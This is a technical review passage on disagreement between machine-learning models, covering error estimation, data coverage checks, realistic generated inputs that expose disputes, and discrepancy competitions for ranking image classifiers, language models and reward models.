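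Ganesh and colleagues prove their result for two datasets that differ in a single case, assuming that all the good models find one version of that case at least as hard as the other. This assumption fails when both versions lie near the boundary. For datasets that differ in more cases, they offer a conjecture and experiments that support it. The result matters when disagreement is used to monitor data collection, because a drop in disagreement could mean that the new cases made the classes overlap more rather than filling a gap.

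Data can also be missing within existing cases, when some of their values are absent. On a dataset for predicting income, multiplicity ranged from 14% to 24% depending on how Ganesh and colleagues filled in those values, even though the dataset contained the same people each time.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, trace some disagreement to mislabelled or unusual cases and some to local bias, where one model's predictions are systematically too high or too low in an area. Correcting the unusual labels didn't consistently reduce disagreement by itself. A method that compares models in pairs did much better:

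1. Find the two models that disagree most on a validation set, and collect the cases where one predicts a clearly higher probability than the other.
2. Use the true labels of these cases to decide which model does worse on them.
3. Move that model's predictions towards the labels and the pool's average, provided that the change passes a check on the validation data.
4. Apply the same correction to test cases on which the two models disagree in the same direction.

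After repeated rounds, disagreement often fell close to zero while accuracy remained competitive. Many of the disagreements therefore didn't require data from a new part of the input space, since labels from the same source were enough to correct one of the models. However, the models learned less than the fall in disagreement suggests, because moving predictions towards a common average reduces disagreement even if the average is wrong. Haghighat and colleagues also note that the method can't correct a bias that all the models share, since that bias produces no disagreement.

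### Disagreement as an estimate of error

If disagreement reflected what models haven't learned, one could use it to estimate their error without labels. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that this works under a certain condition for neural networks that differ only because of randomness in training.

Suppose there are two labels, and a share $q$ of the trained networks label an input positive. Two networks picked at random disagree on that input with probability $2q(1-q)$. Suppose also that the networks as a group are calibrated, so that among all inputs with the same $q$, a share $q$ are positive. On these inputs, a randomly picked network wrongly predicts positive with probability $q(1-q)$ and wrongly predicts negative with the same probability, so its error rate is also $2q(1-q)$. Averaged over all inputs, the disagreement rate therefore equals the error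 rate.

Without calibration, the disagreement rate no longer equals the error rate. If 90% of the networks predict positive but only half of such inputs are positive, the disagreement rate is 18% and the error rate is 50%. If all the networks agree and are wrong, the rates are 0% and 100%. Kirsch and Gal (2022) show in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when the estimate is most needed. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

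A more cautious approach is to estimate an upper bound on a classifier's error after the inputs have changed. This involves training a second classifier to agree with the first on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled new data. The bound is the first classifier's error on the old data, plus the increase in disagreement from the old data to the new, plus a correction for sample size. If the first classifier's error on the old data is 10%, and the two classifiers disagree on 5% of the old cases and 25% of the new ones, the bound is 10% + (25% − 5%) = 30% before the correction.

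This approach accounts for data coverage only indirectly. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that where old and new data overlap, the second classifier has to both agree and disagree with the first on the same kind of input. They assume that disagreement in the overlap should be no higher on the new data than on the old, because the old data cover this area well. They use a classifier that tells old inputs from new ones to estimate where the overlap lies. In their experiments, this improved the estimates and the bound remained valid.

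The bound also depends on finding the largest disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a search that stops short underestimates this disagreement, which lowers the bound on the error and may put it below the true error. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) objects that such methods can also raise false alarms after harmless changes, because they assume that error rises when the inputs change.

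No method that uses only inputs and predictions can fully avoid these problems. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) illustrates why with a model that predicts which customers will leave a service. Customers who start using the service less are more likely to leave, but recorded activity can also drop because a fault in joining the data tables lost some records, which makes customers no more likely to leave than before. The model may receive the same inputs in both cases, but its error differs. In the experiments, an estimate that assumed faulty records was accurate when that was the cause and did worse than the baseline when behaviour had changed.

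### Telling the causes apart

The most direct check for missing data is to measure how far a disputed input is from the training points. Meyer and Pebesma define a dissimilarity index

$$\mathrm{DI}(x) = \frac{\min_i d(x, x_i)}{\bar d}$$

where $d$ is the distance after standardising the features and weighting them by their importance in the model, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between training points. If the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, the index is 1.07. They set a cutoff from the training data, measuring each point's distance only to points outside its own cross-validation fold (the group that is held out together in testing).

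In 972 simulated mapping tasks, a cutoff at the 95th percentile worked best. Below it, the forest's true error differed from its cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, and above it the true error was considerably higher. The weights come from the model, so two models can have different indexes for the same input, and it makes sense to compute both.

The nearest training point may be a lone outlier, so *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) counts how many training points lie within the cutoff distance. In a simulation with 100 randomly placed samples, the forest's error was 0.10 over the whole map but 0.044 where at least one training point was within that distance, and the error tended to fall as the count rose. Both studies relate coverage to the error of random forests on simulated maps, but neither tests whether coverage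 predicts disagreement between models.

Another check is to refit each model on resampled data. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) explains that this matters even if the training procedure always gives the same model for the same dataset, because another sample from the same population would have given a different dataset. One can also compare the models' predictions at points near the disputed input. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines local discrepancy as the average share of conflicting predictions that a pool of models makes at points sampled near the input.

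Refitting can make a prediction look well supported in a region with no training data. If we resampled the dense rings, the RBF machine with $\gamma = 4$ would almost always label the centre negative and the cubic machine would almost always label it positive, even though there are no training points there. The next table shows what the checks would find in the three examples.

| Check | Centre of the rings | 52% repay | Exactly one feature on |
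|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training point | 1 unit away | Same position | Same position |
| Refit on resampled data | Each machine keeps its label | The label often changes | Linear models switch between near-ties; the tree stays the same |
| New labels from the region | Unknown in advance | Nearly even split | One label per combination |
| Retrain with the new labels | Dispute may end | Dispute ends, error stays near 48% | Linear models still get a quarter wrong |

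New labels are the only way to check which model is right, and the number needed depends on the cause of the disagreement. If nearly all the cases at the centre of the rings have the same label, 50 labels would make that clear. For the loan applicants, 50 labels would include about 26 repayments, or 52%, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. The lender would need roughly 2,400 labels to establish that the true share is above 50%.

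## Could the generated inputs occur in practice, and how often?

Nobody can collect labels for a disputed region unless real cases occur there. A search over all possible inputs doesn't guarantee that they do, because the guidance function measures only how the models behave. Kıral and colleagues point out that when the inputs are images, vast parts of the input space correspond to no plausible image, and the guidance function may be low in some of those parts too. The models do give different labels there, but the difference may never affect anyone.

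### In range but impossible

A common safeguard is to keep each feature within its observed range, but this ignores the relations between features. Suppose two features, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.95. Values of 1.5 and −1.5 are each ordinary on their own. But the difference between the two features has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so an input that combines these values is 9.5 standard deviations from the average difference.

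Some feature values logically constrain others. The FICO data record how many months ago an applicant last opened an account, and how many accounts the applicant opened in the last 12 months. If the first number is greater than 12, the second has to be 0. When Kıral and colleagues sampled applicants on whom XGBoost and logistic regression disagree, both features tended to have higher values than in the test data. Their plots show each feature separately, so the long gaps and the many new accounts could belong to different applicants. But the guidance function allows one applicant to have both, so it would be worth counting how many of the sampled applicants do.

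The same data include the ages of an applicant's oldest and newest accounts, and an average age that has to lie between the two. If a sampler drew all three independently from the same range, only one draw in six would put them in the right order.

Learning algorithms work with lists of feature values, while people judge the things those values describe. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) notes that much of the feature space corresponds to nothing a person could label. If the features are word counts, for example, most combinations of counts don't match any sentence.

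### Baum and Lang's digits

Baum and Lang ran into this problem in 1992, when they tried to train a classifier of handwritten digits with membership queries, in which the algorithm constructs an input and requests its label. Their algorithm took two images with different labels, such as a 5 and a 7, and searched for the point between them where the label changes. Each new label halves the interval, so ten labels narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length.

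Query learning had worked in earlier tests, where a computer supplied the answers. Baum and Lang used randomly generated networks as the functions to learn, and such a network has a definite label for every input. On the larger tasks, query learning compared well with ordinary training, which was still stuck at 90% accuracy on the training data after 150 hours of computing.

Baum and Lang's query algorithm failed when people answered its queries. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the algorithm typically asked about a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent. *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) gives a somewhat different account, based on a passage from the original paper. Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes if they had to type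 a label for one image after another, so they let people scan through the images with a mouse and click on one that seemed to lie "right at the edge of recognizability". Three algorithms that learned from ordinary labelled examples did better than the one that used queries. Baum and Lang suggested that finding the boundary was beyond human competence.

If people couldn't label the blurs, the inputs were at fault, but if they couldn't find the edge consistently, the problem may have been the question they were asked. *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* takes the second view and argues that researchers gave up on membership queries too easily, since other questions would suit people better.

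A later experiment supports a third possibility, that the images between the digits were poor. In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (2017), an oracle (the person or system that supplies the right answer) answers almost the same question. The oracle sees images along a line and marks where the class changes. This time a generative model produced the images, and marking the boundary gave better results than labelling single images.

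Lewis and Gale raised a similar objection for text. Lecture slides from MIT quote their view that a text written by a learning algorithm is "unlikely to be a legitimate natural language expression". Searching only between real cases, as Renard and colleagues' DIG does, doesn't solve the problem, because Baum and Lang's blurred images also lay between two real digits.

Angluin and colleagues responded with a learning model in which a person may answer "I don't know" about an input, and the final classifier may then give that input any label. By this standard, a disagreement about a blur isn't a fault in either model. That seems right for digits, because a blur has no true label. It is less convincing for a loan applicant with a strange but possible record, because the bank still has to decide on the application.

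Restricting queries to real cases can also mean that the learner needs many more labels. In *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, Wang and Dughmi (2026) note that for some kinds of classifier, including straight-line boundaries in two dimensions, the error falls only polynomially with the number of labels if the learner has to choose from existing cases, but exponentially if it can construct its own. These results assume that every constructed input has a correct label that someone can supply, an assumption that failed for Baum and Lang.

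### Anchors, fixed features and rules

An anchor keeps generated inputs near a real case, but it allows the same distance in every direction. If the two correlated features are equal at the anchor and each varies independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.71, over twice that in the real data. Even before the guidance function has any effect, the features differ by more than two of the real data's standard deviations for that difference in about 37% of draws, compared with 5% of real cases.

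A tighter anchor fixes this only by shrinking the search. For the difference to have its real spread, each feature can vary by only 0.22, less than a quarter of its own real spread. Kıral and colleagues allow a different penalty weight for each feature, but separate weights don't capture relations between features either. A penalty based on the data's covariance matrix, like the one in their result for linear regression, would allow large steps along the correlation and only small steps across it.

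To study a particular group, one can also fix some features, such as age or race, and sample the others. The sampled features can still conflict with the fixed ones. For example, with age fixed at 20, the sampler could generate 25 years of employment.

Explicit rules can exclude impossible inputs. The simplest way is to give any input that breaks a rule a density of zero, so that the acceptance test always rejects it. Kıral and colleagues leave constraints between features to future work. Somebody has to know the rules and write them down, and strict rules can stall the sampler. If a total must equal the sum of its parts, almost no random proposal will qualify, so it is better to sample the parts and calculate the total. Rules also don't exclude inputs that are possible but unlikely, such as a 20-year-old with an income of $900,000.

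### Searching a latent space

Because nobody can write down rules for which combinations of 784 pixels look like a digit, Kıral and colleagues search for images in the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, its latent code, and the decoder $\varphi$ turns a code back into an image. The sampler draws codes $z$ using the guidance function $G(\varphi(z))$, so every generated image is one that the decoder can produce.

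They used a latent space with 10 dimensions to compare two networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The networks were a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, and a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The guidance function steered generation towards images that the two networks would label differently, such as 0 for the convolutional network and 1 for the perceptron, or 2 and 5.

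Some of the resulting images were shapeless mixtures of two digits, much like Baum and Lang's blurs. This is unsurprising because the decoder turns every code into some image. If the codes of 3s and 8s lie in one continuous space, any path between them passes through images that are not clearly either digit. Kıral and colleagues also anchored the search at a real 3 and generated images close to it that one of the networks classified as an 8. These images are probably more useful, since a person is more likely to be able to tell which label is right. The paper compares only example images, so it doesn't show how often the search produces each kind.

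Not all codes are equally typical. VAE training usually pushes the codes of real images towards a standard normal distribution, and one can take this into account by adding $\tau\lVert z \rVert^2/2$ to the guidance function. The density of the codes is then

$$\pi(z) \propto e^{-G(\varphi(z))/\tau}\; e^{-\lVert z \rVert^2/2}$$

This is the generative model's distribution, reweighted towards inputs on which the two models disagree. Without the added term or an anchor, the sampler does not favour typical codes over codes that hardly any real image would have.

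### Images on which two classifiers disagree most

Larger generative models can produce much more realistic pictures. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text. They run it in a deterministic mode, so that the image depends only on the starting noise and on the signals that guide each step. For two classifiers $f$ and $g$ and a class $y$, they adjust both to maximise

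$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$$

The search starts from random noise and the prompt "a photograph of" followed by the class name. Adjusting the pixels directly would tend to produce images that fool a classifier through changes people can't interpret.

The first comparison was between a standard image network and one trained to withstand small perturbations. Maximising the robust network's confidence in the intended class while minimising the standard network's gave objects with the right shape but smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The standard network's confidence fell to zero, although a person would still recognise the objects. The images therefore show that the robust network relies more on shape than the standard one does.

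In the second comparison, many of the generated images did not show the intended class. Augustin and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP can classify an image by choosing the class whose name matches it best. The search produced images of waffles that CLIP classified as "waffle iron", stone bridges that it classified as "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table that it classified as "wooden spoon". For "space bar", the search produced an image of those words in front of a starry background.

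They then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, for similar pictures, and CLIP made the same mistakes on the real images. This is the most direct check of realism in any of these image studies, because it replaces the generated input with a real one. It doesn't show how common the mistakes are, because they searched for exactly these descriptions.

Sometimes neither classifier can be right. When the search compared two ordinary ImageNet networks on the class "goblet", it produced images of empty wine glasses. One network labelled them "goblet" and the other "red wine", but according to Augustin and colleagues the images contain no ImageNet object. A person asked for the correct label could settle the disagreement only if "none of these" were a permitted answer.

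### Does the image still show the stated class?

A generated image can be realistic and still have the wrong label. For example, a search for cat images that a classifier gets wrong might produce a realistic tiger, which the classifier correctly labels "tiger". *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* proposes RiskyDiff, a method for generating images that a classifier gets wrong but that still belong to their intended class.

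RiskyDiff describes each image by a CLIP embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the image shows. It works as follows:

1. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to the embeddings of real validation images of the class, and draw new embeddings from it.
2. Keep the embeddings for which a small separate network predicts that the classifier will make a mistake.
3. Generate an image from each of them with a diffusion model. At every step, push the image towards a higher classification loss and a better CLIP match with the name of the class.

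The next table shows the share of images that networks misclassified. The first column of results covers four target networks, each with images generated for it. The other two columns use only the images generated for ResNet-50, one of the four.

| Dataset | Each network on its own images | ResNet-50 | Three other networks on ResNet-50's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 78.5–85.5% | 78.5% | 61.0–62.5% |
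| ImageNet | 68.2–71.5% | 71.5% | 39.0–42.6% |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 19.3–56.9% | 56.9% | 30.7–46.8% |
| NICO++ (objects in varied surroundings) | 39.2–41.3% | 40.2% | 6.4–12.7% |

The low transfer on NICO++ means that many of these images are also model-contrastive. ResNet-50 was wrong on 40.2% of the images and each of the other networks was wrong on at most 12.7%, so ResNet-50 must disagree with each other network on at least 27.5% of the images.

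Several networks may be marked wrong on the same image because it is difficult, or because it no longer shows the stated class and they all label it correctly. High transfer, which the paper treats as a strength, is therefore good evidence only if the images still show the stated class. The paper checks this with the CLIP match, the researchers' own inspection of images, and the accuracy of networks retrained on them. It doesn't include a study in which independent people labelled the images.

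CLIP is a weak check for this purpose. RiskyDiff's CLIP score compares the image with the name of the class. CLIP classified images the same way in Augustin and colleagues' experiment, where it classified a waffle as a waffle iron. The diffusion model also takes CLIP embeddings as input, so the check isn't independent of the generator.

The method's settings show how closely errors and label changes go together. With ResNet-50 on NICO++, a stronger push towards misclassification raised the error rate from 6.9% at the weakest setting to 73.8% at the strongest. The researchers found that many more images lost their class once the push was more than twice their usual setting, where the error rate is 58.8%. Strengthening the CLIP match lowered the error rate from 41.3% without it to 15.9% at the highest setting, probably both because many of the original errors came from images that had left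 the class and because the stronger constraint produced more typical, and therefore easier, images.

A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fifth of the generated images no longer show the stated class and the classifier correctly calls them something else. If it is wrong on 25% of the rest, the measured error rate is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.40$$

This is close to the rate on NICO++, but only half of the apparent errors are real. Labeling a few hundred randomly chosen images would be enough to estimate the share that had changed class. Measures that compare whole collections of images can't replace these labels. One such measure, FID, hardly changed (from 17.5 to 17.2) when the stronger CLIP match cut the error rate from 40.2% to 15.9%.

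### The generative model has gaps too

Searching through a generative model can also miss disagreements. Augustin and colleagues say that their search can find any problematic case as long as the diffusion model can generate it. If that model can't generate a certain medical device, or always shows it from the front, the search won't reveal that two classifiers disagree about the device seen from behind.

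The problem is worst when the generative model learns from the same data as the classifiers. Suppose a lender's records include no self-employed applicants. A generator trained on those records will rarely produce such applicants, so the search will miss a disagreement about them. The realism constraint then hides a gap in the training data that the lender should fill by collecting data on these applicants.

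The generative model can also produce points in gaps where no real inputs occur. A VAE trained on the two concentric rings has a connected latent space and a continuous decoder, so the set of points it can produce is also connected. If it can produce points on both rings, it must also be able to produce some in the empty band between them. Yet it may never produce points at the centre, where the RBF and cubic SVMs disagree, even though that disagreement led to the search.

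*Active learning for data streams* (2023) recommends generative models for constructing queries for deep learning, and for images, searching with one is clearly better than searching over unrestricted pixels. For tabular data with known rules, it makes sense to run the search both with and without a generative model. Inputs found only by the unrestricted search are worth showing to an expert in the field, who may recognise them as rare or impossible cases.

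### From generated inputs to a real rate

Even when every generated input could occur, disagreement can be far more common among them than among real cases, as it was on the FICO data (90.1% against 5.5%). Let $p$ be the distribution of real cases and $\pi$ the distribution of the sampler. The real rate is

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}[f_1(x) \neq f_2(x)]\big]$$

while the sampler's figure is the same average over $\pi$. In principle, one could correct for the difference by giving each generated input the weight $p(x)/\pi(x)$. But nobody knows $p$ for 23 related features, and a few inputs with very large weights could dominate the result.

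A much simpler method is to run both models on a random sample of real cases and count the disagreements. This needs no labels, so the sample can be large. If the FICO figure of 5.5% came from 2,000 independent applicants, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.5% to 6.5%.

When the count is zero, the real rate needn't be. With a rate of $r$, the probability of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent cases is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 0.05:

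$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If two models agree on all 2,000 cases in a random sample of real applications, the 95% upper confidence bound on their disagreement rate is about 0.15%. A bank with a million applications a year could therefore still have up to 1,500 disagreements a year. The bank would need about 30,000 sampled cases without a disagreement to lower the bound to 0.01%.

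The bound holds only if the cases are independent and resemble future ones. If the 2,000 cases are transactions by 200 customers, and each customer's transactions are nearly alike, there are effectively only 200 cases and the bound rises to 1.5%. A sample from last year gives no guarantee about a new product or group of customers.

Generated inputs can make the estimate more precise by identifying a group to sample separately. Suppose two models often disagree on generated applicants who haven't opened an account for five years. If 1% of real applicants are in this group and the models disagree on 60% of them, the group contributes 0.6 percentage points to the overall disagreement rate. If the models never disagree on 2,000 random applicants outside the group, everyone else contributes at most 0.15 points. The overall rate is then between about 0.6% and 0.75%, apart from the sampling error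 in the 60%. An ordinary random sample of 2,000 applicants would contain about 12 disagreements, which gives a much wider interval, from 0.3% to 1%. This method works only if the group is defined before anyone looks at the real cases used in the estimate.

If no real applicant in the sample fits the description, the disagreement may be an artefact of the search, or such applicants may be too rare to appear in the sample. If none of 2,000 applicants fit, such applicants probably make up less than 0.15% of the population.

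### Counting inputs for two language models

In *MODEL-DIFF*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) try to measure how much of the input space two language models treat differently. A language model assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the sequence's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is low when that probability is high. Liu and colleagues use NLL to judge whether a sequence is realistic, and count only sequences whose NLL falls in a chosen low range. The range excludes the very lowest values because sequences with those values consist of repeated words that make no sense.

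Sequences are far too numerous to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{117}$ sequences of 25 tokens. Model-diff estimates the counts by sampling:

1. Sample sequences that model A finds probable by repeatedly changing tokens at random and favouring changes that lower the NLL.
2. Correct for this preference by reweighting, so that every sequence in the chosen range counts equally.
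3. Give these sequences to model B and record the difference between the two models' NLLs.
4. Repeat the process with the models swapped.

The two samples still need a common scale, because nobody knows how many sequences each represents. Liu and colleagues use the sequences that both models place in the range, since their true number is the same whichever model the search starts from. In their example, 80 of the 100 sequences sampled from A also fall in B's range, and B gives a higher NLL than A to 60 of the 100 and a lower one to 40. Of the 300 sequences sampled from B, 200 also fall in A's range, and A gives a higher NLL than B to 150 of the 300 and a lower one to 150. Dividing the higher and lower counts by 80 for A's sample and by 200 for B's gives 0.75, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, or 3 : 2 : 3 : 3, which matches a full count.

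They checked the method on two small models trained on sequences of eight digits, where one can list all 100 million inputs. The next table shows the results for these and larger models. Each figure is relative to the number of A's sequences to which B gives a higher NLL.

| Model A, model B | A's sequences, B's NLL higher | A's sequences, B's NLL lower | B's sequences, A's NLL lower | B's sequences, A's NLL higher |
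|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, sampled | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Small models, full count | 1 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium (25 tokens) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium (100 tokens) | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
| Llama, Llama 2 (25 tokens) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

The check is convincing for the small models, but it can't show whether the sampler reaches every important region for the larger ones. The figures imply that about 30 times as many 100-token sequences fall in the chosen range for GPT-2 medium as for GPT-2 small.

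The almost complete disagreement between the larger models is less dramatic than it sounds, because any higher NLL counts as disagreement, however small the difference. Selection also contributes, since A's sample favors sequences to which A assigns high probability, and B often assigns them a lower one. This doesn't always happen. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of GPT-2 small, the original model gave almost all of the noisy copy's sequences a lower NLL than the copy did. They suggest that this pattern could help detect copied models.

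A low NLL is also an imperfect test of whether a text makes sense. Liu and colleagues chose sampled sequences on which the two GPT-2 models differed clearly and had people score them from 0 ("completely bad") to 1 ("perfectly good"). The average score, weighted by the estimated counts, was 0.56 for the small model's sequences and 0.58 for the medium model's. Much of the text the method counts is therefore poor, even within a range chosen to contain understandable text.

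Liu and colleagues weight every sequence equally so that the result doesn't depend on which uses a benchmark's designers foresaw. Wei and colleagues leave probabilities out of their certification sets for a similar reason. But counting sequences equally can give a very different result from weighting them by how often they occur in use. Model-diff counts a 25-token sequence with an NLL of 2 and another with an NLL of 4 once each, but if the NLL is an average per token, as in the usual training loss, the first is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, times as probable under the model.

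Suppose two models give the same output on 1,000 common requests, which make up 99% of everything people type, and differ on a billion other sequences. The models differ on 99.9999% of inputs by count, but users would see a difference in at most 1% of their requests. Estimating the second figure requires a sample of the requests people actually send.

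## Do these inputs help to choose, test or retrain models?

True labels often take far more effort to obtain than predictions. If borderline inputs and inputs on which models disagree are unusually informative, labeling a few of them could replace labeling many random inputs. The evidence for this is good for choosing between two models, but much more mixed for retraining one.

### Experiments that tell two curves apart

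Statisticians studied a version of this problem decades ago. Measuring where two candidate curves are furthest apart can fail to show which one is right. Suppose a scientist can take only a few measurements of a quantity that she thinks either follows the curve $x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1 or stays constant at an unknown level. If she guesses a constant of 0.3, the largest gaps are at −1 and 1. But if the quantity follows $x^2$, measurements taken only there will all be close to 1, and a constant of 1 fits them as well as $x^2$ does.

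Atkinson and Fedorov (1975) therefore let the rival model adapt. As *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) explains, they fix one curve $\eta_1$ and choose the design $\xi$, the share of measurements to take at each point, so that even the best-fitting version of the rival $\eta_2$ misses by as much as possible:

$$\max_\xi \, \min_\theta \, \sum_x \xi(x)\,\big(\eta_1(x) - \eta_2(x, \theta)\big)^2$$

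In the example, the best constant is the average of $x^2$ over the measurements, so the remaining deviation is the variance of $x^2$. The variance is largest, at 1/4, when the scientist takes half the measurements at 0 and the rest at −1, 1 or both. Evenly spread measurements give a variance of 4/45, so she would need 2.8 times as many for equally strong evidence. In a small simulation in *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs*, such optimal designs also made the usual statistical test better at telling two polynomial curves apart.

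The weakness is that the scientist has to specify the first curve in advance, and *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) warns that a wrong guess can matter a lot. If the scientist assumes $x^2$ and measures only at 0 and −1, but the true curve is $x^2 + x$, both values will be about 0 and the data will look constant. Moving some of the measurements from −1 to 1 would be just as good for $x^2$ and would reveal the mistake. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) shows that the best design is generally not unique, so the scientist can often pick a safer one.

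Comparing two trained classifiers is easier than deciding which model family suits the data, because trained classifiers don't change while we collect labels. When we compare families, either model could adapt when retrained, so its next version may correctly classify an input that the current one gets wrong.

### Labelling only the disputes

Two classifiers can differ in accuracy only on inputs they label differently. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so knowing the true label doesn't help compare them. On the FICO data, XGBoost and logistic regression disagree on 5.5% of applicants, and XGBoost is correct on 62% of those. We would need true labels for about 1,250 randomly chosen applicants before the expected accuracy gap of 1.3 points exceeded its 95% margin of error. If we sampled randomly from only the applicants the models disagree on, about 65 labels would be enough.

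The maximum discrepancy competition goes further and asks people to label only the inputs on which the models differ most. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, used it to rank 11 image classifiers trained on ImageNet:

1. They collected 168,000 unlabelled photographs from Flickr and ran every classifier on them.
2. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they measured how far apart the two predicted labels were in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Two water birds are close together there, while a fountain and a church are far apart.
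3. They kept the 30 images with the largest distance, provided that both classifiers had a confidence of at least 0.8. They also limited how many images could have the same predicted label.
4. Five graduate students judged whether each image contained the objects that the two classifiers had named.
5. They combined the results for all pairs into one ranking.

The confidence rule excludes inputs that are risky for either model. Wang and colleagues argue that a mistake near the boundary is less useful for improving a classifier.

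The students labelled 1,650 images. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of them, so only about half the labels distinguished between the models. Both were right on 32.9%, which can happen when an image contains several objects, and both were wrong on 13.6%.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL-ResNeXt101 | 85.4% | 1 | 2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 2 | 1 |
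| PNASNet-5 | 82.7% | 3 | 7 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 4 | 4 |
| SENet154 | 81.3% | 5 | 3 |
| WRN101-2 | 78.9% | 6 | 6 |
| SE-ResNet-101 | 78.4% | 7 | 5 |
| ResNeXt101 | 78.2% | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet101 | 77.4% | 9 | 10 |
| VGG16 | 73.4% | 10 | 9 |
| ResNet34 | 73.3% | 11 | 11 |

Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rankings, although the ranks in the table give 0.87. They suggest that networks like VGG16 may do better on hard images, because VGG16 ranks above ResNet101 despite being four points less accurate on ImageNet.

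That may be true, but the competition doesn't estimate accuracy. Suppose classifiers A and B disagree on 1,000 images, and A is right on 600 and B on 400. If B is right on 20 of the 30 most extreme disagreements, the competition will favour B even though A is more accurate. Someone would have to label a random sample of ordinary Flickr photographs to find out which ranking describes them better. Wang and colleagues say that the competition should complement accuracy rather than replace it, and that it assumes reasonably good models.

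They also found that the ranking was fairly stable with more than 15 images per pair. However, they compared it with the ranking from all 30 images, which include those in the smaller set, so some of the agreement comes from this overlap.

### Competitions between language models

In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to eight language models. Because two written answers are rarely identical, the researchers chose instructions for which the models' answers were least similar in meaning. They also penalized instructions that resembled those already chosen, because without the penalty four of the ten writing tasks involved poetry. In each of four areas, they chose ten instructions for every pair of models from a pool of 30,000. Thirteen postgraduates then compared 280 pairs of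 answers per area.

The top five models came out in the same order as on Chatbot Arena, a website where many users vote on pairs of answers. Feng and colleagues also compared their selection with random selection for seven models on mathematics. The reference was accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The published ranks give a correlation with the reference of 0.96 for their selection and 0.79 for random selection. Two other methods, based on the probabilities that the models assign to words, have correlations of 0.82 and 0.68. This is the right kind of test, but it includes only one random draw, and three of the models are within five points of one another on GSM8K, so chance could easily have changed their order.

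Two answers can be dissimilar without either being wrong. In the writing tasks, the judges preferred longer answers, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 455 words, compared with 221 for ChatGLM3-6B's. The writing results may therefore partly reflect length.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, compared ten reward models, which score answers to predict what people would prefer. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they picked the ten pairs of answers on which the two models' preferences differed most in strength or direction. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged these 450 pairs of answers. In a check on 200 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

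The ranking hardly changed over five runs with different prompts and answers, while rankings from random pairs varied much more. This is good evidence that random pairs waste many judgements, although a stable ranking can still be wrong.

The best reward model agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its disputes and the worst on 24.9%. These figures compare the models with each other and don't measure their accuracy. When two reward models prefer different answers, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the average (here 49.9%) has to be near 50% no matter how good the models are. The lowest-ranked model did much better on a fixed benchmark, RewardBench 2, and Luo and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks may overestimate its robustness. But it could also be a fairly good model whose rivals do better on unusually contentious answers.

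### Which cases does only one model catch?

A ranking doesn't describe where a model is weak. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-From-Disagreement*, address this by training a further classifier on the disputes. The team works at the payment company Visa and wanted to help practitioners decide whether to replace a model already in use. Their method is as follows:

1. Let each model flag the same share of cases, such as the 15% to which it gives the highest scores.
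2. Keep the cases that only one of the models flags.
3. Use the true labels to separate correct flags from false alarms.
4. For each of these groups, train a classifier, which they call a discriminator, to predict which model flagged the case.
5. Use SHAP to find out which features the discriminator relies on.

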